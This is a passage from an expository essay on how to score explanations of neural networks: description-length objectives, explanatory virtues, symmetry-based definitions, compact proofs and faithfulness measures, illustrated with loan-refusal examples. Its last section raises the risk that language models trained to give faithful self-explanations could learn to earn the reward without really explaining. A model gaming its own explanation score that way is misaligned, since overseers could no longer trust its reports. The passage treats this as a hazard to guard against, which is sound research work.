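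Their example is a small linear classifier that identifies an animal and its colour from 64 numbers. They allow 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each part or connection. As a single table of weights, the classifier takes 2,096 bits. Dividing it into an animal part and a colour part, both fed by a shared earlier stage, reduces this to 1,824. The colour part doesn't need the shared stage, so cutting that connection separates the two tasks and reduces the total to 1,744 bits.

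Under their *parsimony criterion*, rewriting a network improves the explanation only if it saves at least as many bits in describing the network as it adds in relating the parts to human concepts. The last cut saved 80 bits, so it would have failed the criterion if the new parts had taken 100 more bits to explain to a person. The new parts were, if anything, easier to explain.

Nobody has a reliable way to count those bits. Gauderis and colleagues note that researchers have mostly worked on shortening the representation and have studied interpretation complexity much less. They suggest choosing a code that gives short descriptions to whatever people understand easily. The code above uses 4 bits for each of the 16 possible two-input gates. If our readers found "both" and "either" easiest, we could instead give those two gates 2-bit codes and the other 14 gates 5-bit codes. Each gate in a tree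 of "same?" gates would then take 5 bits instead of 4.

If a code ranked every description by how easily people understand it, a shorter description would, by definition, never be harder to understand. But finding such a code is difficult, and would take experiments with people as well as mathematics.

### Is there always something to understand?

Even a perfect code would be of little use if networks relied on concepts that people can't grasp. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use the term *alien concepts* for those that no translation could make clear. The term excludes unfamiliar concepts that people could learn with effort or a good explanation.

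Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposite view the *principle of explanatory optimism*. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitably capable system, and in its weak form, they can understand most of it. They suggest that, just as any universal computer can simulate any other, minds above some threshold may be able to understand one another if they have enough time, notes and tools. They don't define the threshold or argue that the principle is true. They present it as a conjecture that research on networks' inner workings depends on, and ask others to make it precise and then prove or refute it.

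The network that adds numbers by rotating them uses a method few people would have thought of, yet researchers worked it out. This is encouraging, but researchers tend to study and publish the cases they can solve. A network that relies on thousands of unrelated rules would pose a different problem, because each rule might be familiar but there might be too many for anyone to follow the whole.

Gauderis and colleagues point out that their theorems don't assume the conjecture. They say that if a network's parts have no simple interpretation, the search for a shorter description will fail, and that failure will tell us so. This is right only if the code already reflects what people understand. With an ordinary code, the search could succeed and return a short list of parts that people don't understand.

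### A list of virtues

Philosophers of science have long discussed how to choose between theories, and many of them doubt that one measure is enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect criteria from four accounts of good explanation and apply them to networks. Part of their motivation is that two research groups had published explanations of how a network performs the same task, both apparently valid, that contradicted each other. These are some of their criteria for an explanation E:

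| Virtue | Measure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | P(data given E), the probability of the observed data if E is true |
| Co-explanation | log of P(all the data given E) divided by the product of P(each item given E) |
| Fruitfulness | P(new data given E) |
| Simplicity | The number of entities, the number of bits, or the length of the shortest program that produces E |
| Hard to vary | No small change to E increases log P(data given E) − complexity of E |
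| Lawfulness | Whether E appeals to general principles |

Co-explanation measures whether an explanation connects observations. Suppose a scanner has a 1/2 chance of being faulty, and a faulty scanner makes the network grade every scan too high. Each of two scans then has a 1/2 chance of being graded too high. If the grades were independent, the chance of both being too high would be 1/4, but because both scans come from the same scanner, the chance is 1/2. The explanation gains log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/4) = 1 bit by connecting them. Co-explanation is close to what Kitcher wanted from unification.

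The list overlaps with the single objective. Since −log₂ P(data given E) is the number of bits needed to correct E, an explanation is hard to vary when no small change reduces the total number of bits in the explanation and its corrections. This is the same total that the statisticians use, but with the search limited to nearby explanations.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't say how to weigh the virtues against each other, so their list can't always decide between two explanations. Even simplicity alone may not decide, because the four-input tree with three gates is simpler than a 16-row table if we count entities, but the table is simpler if we count bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the right measure an open question. They also find that current methods neglect unification and general principles, which suggests that a search guided only by error and length on one task could miss something scientists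 value.

### Definitions that begin with the user

Another proposal makes the audience part of the definition. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, define interpretability by what must stay the same when we translate between a network and a user. They have four conditions:

- The user can predict the network's output by translating the input into their own terms and reasoning from there.
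- The network keeps only the information that the task requires.
- A concept applies to the same things for the network as for the user.
- The network's calculation has a form that the user can reason with.

To illustrate the last condition, they compare a student who can reason only with weighted sums and a researcher who can also use a term like a ReLU. Their example is a rule that answers yes when two inputs differ, which is the "same?" gate with its answers reversed. No weighted sum with a cut-off can give a yes for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and a no for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the student can't represent the gate. The researcher can write it as

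1 − x₁ − x₂ + 2 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The gate takes 4 bits for both of them, but by this definition it is interpretable only to the researcher. A code that is the same for everyone would not capture this difference.

The conditions are strict. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that feature attribution fails one because it works with the raw inputs, and that sparse autoencoders fail another because their features need not combine in a form a user can reason with. Gauderis and colleagues object that such conditions suit networks designed to be interpretable but are hard to apply to existing networks. They prefer a scale of how interpretable a network is.

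A later version of the proposal does provide a scale. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) start from premises about a particular kind of user, derive conditions from them, and measure how far a network violates each one. Designers can then add the violations to the training loss or build a network that can't violate the conditions. Different premises lead to different theories of interpretability, much as different axioms lead to different geometries. The paper reports language models of this kind that perform as well as ordinary ones.

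*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) raises two objections to the definition by symmetries. The first is that it is unclear what goes wrong in practice when a method violates one of the conditions. The second is that researchers who look for structure that suits people may overlook other structure that affects the network's behaviour. The second objection also applies to a code that favours familiar concepts. We can reduce this problem by measuring error over the network's whole behaviour, so that anything the familiar concepts leave out appears as error.

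### Turning an explanation into a proof

If we understand how a network works, we should be able to prove something about it without running it on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to score explanations, turning each one into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some number. A better explanation gives a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed accuracy, or both.

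They tested the idea on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. These networks use attention and have no feedforward blocks, but the scoring would work for any design. Each network attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. Running a network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible lists proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. The shorter proofs use what the researchers had learned about the networks, for example that the order of the numbers hardly matters.

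| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's paths separately and ignore order | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Using the separate paths makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next step shortens the proof by much less and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. The networks are still almost perfectly accurate, but a proof has to cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, such as small unexplained differences in several components all pushing the answer in the wrong direction, which rarely happens.

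The same problem has kept the method from working on larger networks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to derive a proof from a *crosscoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features for several layers, so researchers would no longer have to write each proof by hand. On a small language model that writes children's stories, the errors were small enough for a useful guarantee about a single feedforward layer, but still too large for one about the whole model. The paper also describes earlier work by Wu and colleagues on networks that had learned group operations (a kind of abstract arithmetic), in which a more detailed explanation gave a better guarantee with a proof of the same length.

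Proofs have the advantage that nobody has to trust the explainer. But their length measures how much computation they take, and even the shortest proofs in the table take about two million operations. A person would read the strategy behind the proof, and the score doesn't measure how hard that is. An accuracy guarantee also doesn't explain why the network is accurate. A bank that wants to show that postcodes don't matter would have to prove instead that changing the postcode never changes the decision.

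### Six requirements

The proposals measure different things, but we can use them and the failures of earlier methods to list what a complete objective would need. Here, "bits" refers to the objective of Gauderis and colleagues.

| Requirement | Bits | Virtues | Symmetries | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour and inputs to explain | The user chooses | Observed and new data | All inputs | Part of the theorem |
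| Faithfulness under intervention | If the error measure includes it | Explanation must be causal | For concepts, not hidden units | Not required |
| A limit on the translation | A cost that nobody can yet measure | None | Concepts must keep their meaning | No translation into concepts |
| An audience and its vocabulary | Through the choice of code | Through background knowledge | Explicit | None |
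| A measure of complexity | Bits | Three options | Forms the user can reason with | Length of the proof |
| A standard for good reasons | None | None | None | None |

The limit on the translation matters because an unrestricted alignment map can contain the algorithm's answers. If someone explains a network by the 19.5-bit tree but needs a map with millions of settings to find the tree in the hidden values, the explanation is not short, because its length should include the map. Those extra bits belong in a term that Gauderis and colleagues already have, but nobody can measure that term yet, so it doesn't limit anything.

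Faithfulness also needs more detail than a single line in a table. Shanklin and colleagues break a measure of it into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the network counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. One common measure for attribution scores predicts how much the output should change when the input changes from x to x′, and compares this with the actual change:

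error = average of (actual change − predicted change)²

The predicted change is the sum of each feature's score multiplied by the change in that feature. Someone has to decide which inputs x′ to include and whether to use an average at all. An average can look good while the explanation is badly wrong for a few people, so a bank that owes every refused applicant an accurate reason has grounds to look at the worst cases instead.

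### Can an objective decide which reasons are good?

None of the proposals has a standard for good reasons, and more mathematics could not supply one. Suppose two banks in different countries use the loan network, and only one country allows lenders to consider postcodes. Both banks refuse the applicant (1, 0). The network, the faithful explanation, its length and its error are identical, but the postcode is an acceptable reason for only one of the banks. A score calculated from the network and the explanation alone would be the same for both banks, so the standard has to come from outside them.

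We could try to learn the standard from data by asking lenders to rate reasons and training a model to predict their ratings. But if those lenders had always relied on postcodes, the model would rate postcodes highly too. Someone would still have to decide whose ratings count and what to do when the ratings conflict with the law.

Once people have set a standard, software can apply it as a requirement for the network. For example, a bank can list forbidden features, then either penalise the network during training for depending on them or check every faithful explanation against the list.

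The score for explanations shouldn't depend on whether the cause is a good reason for the decision. If it did, the applicant (1, 0) might be falsely told that the problem was income, because the credit for giving a good reason would outweigh the penalty for being false. Optimising such a score would produce rationalisations. It is safer to find out what caused the decision first, using a score that ignores whether the cause is a good reason, and to judge the cause afterwards.

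### Different questions, different objectives

The other requirements also depend on what someone wants to know. An applicant needs the cause of one refusal in ordinary words. An auditor looking for discrimination will read hundreds of pages but can't ignore rare cases. A scientist studying how networks learn arithmetic may accept some errors in return for a principle that applies to many networks. No single choice of inputs, error limit and vocabulary suits all three, so the best explanation for one may be a poor one for another.

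In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation unavoidably depends on the concepts a person starts with and on what the person wants to do with it. They cite a remark by Vaintrob that we can only interpret a network at some chosen scale of precision, and add that we also have to choose how to measure precision. Shanklin and colleagues similarly think that the various measures of faithfulness share one idea, that an explanation should accurately represent the model's behaviour, but that this idea leaves several choices open. We should therefore expect more than one measure of faithfulness.

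Some choices are still better than others. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure, proposed by an American bank, for choosing which reasons to give in a refusal notice. It uses a version of Shapley values to pick a fixed number of reasons by their average contribution. The form of the notice, the legal rules and the purpose of disclosure support some of the choices in this procedure. Others remain unjustified, and the mathematical properties of Shapley values can't justify them.

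Barbiero and colleagues discuss Murphy's view that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will. They reply that a definition can be universal if it includes a place for the user. Similarly, "the simplest explanation for this audience, within this error limit, on these inputs" could be a template for every explanation. But the template excludes very little until someone specifies the audience, error limit and inputs, so Kitcher would count it as a weak unification. Its main use would be to show people who disagree about an explanation which of these they have specified differently.

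The freedom to choose a measure can also be misused. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree, so a bank that chooses its measure after seeing the results can pick the one that favors the explanation it prefers. Auditors should require the bank to choose beforehand and to give reasons for the choice.

### Scoring well without informing anyone

Any score that software optimises can reward something other than what its designers wanted. Suppose a lender's network refuses 98% of applicants, and we look for the shortest explanation with an error of at most 2%. The search would select "The network refuses everyone", which is wrong only for the 2% who are approved, but a refused applicant learns nothing from it about the cause. We could rule it out by measuring the error separately for approvals, or by testing what happens when the income or postcode changes.

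Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a similar trap for the substitute networks that researchers use to interpret language models, such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders. They replaced single words with synonyms and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In the worst layer of each model, the overlap was only 0.27 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. If an objective rewarded this overlap, a substitute with the same features active for every input would score a perfect 1, whatever the model was doing.

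Ladner and Althoff therefore calculate a guaranteed limit on how far a substitute's output can differ from the value it is meant to copy, for all inputs near a given one. Including this limit in training reduced it by about 90% for one layer of the language model GPT-2. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to stay active. Some of the instability probably comes from the model itself, which changed its predicted next word for 21% of the single-word replacements. A faithful substitute should change when the model does, so stability alone is the wrong target.

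*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) scores a language model by whether its explanations of its own answers mention a change to the input when that change influenced the answer. A model that always mentions the change, or never does, scores zero, which removes the two easiest ways to cheat. The paper still warns that a high score doesn't guarantee a good explanation, and suggests that training could produce other behaviour that earns the reward without explaining anything. This is a hypothesis, but leakage in concept bottlenecks is a close precedent.

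As a safeguard, researchers can keep some tests out of the objective, such as whether people can spot faulty refusals by reading the refusal notices. If software later optimises for that test too, they will need another one.
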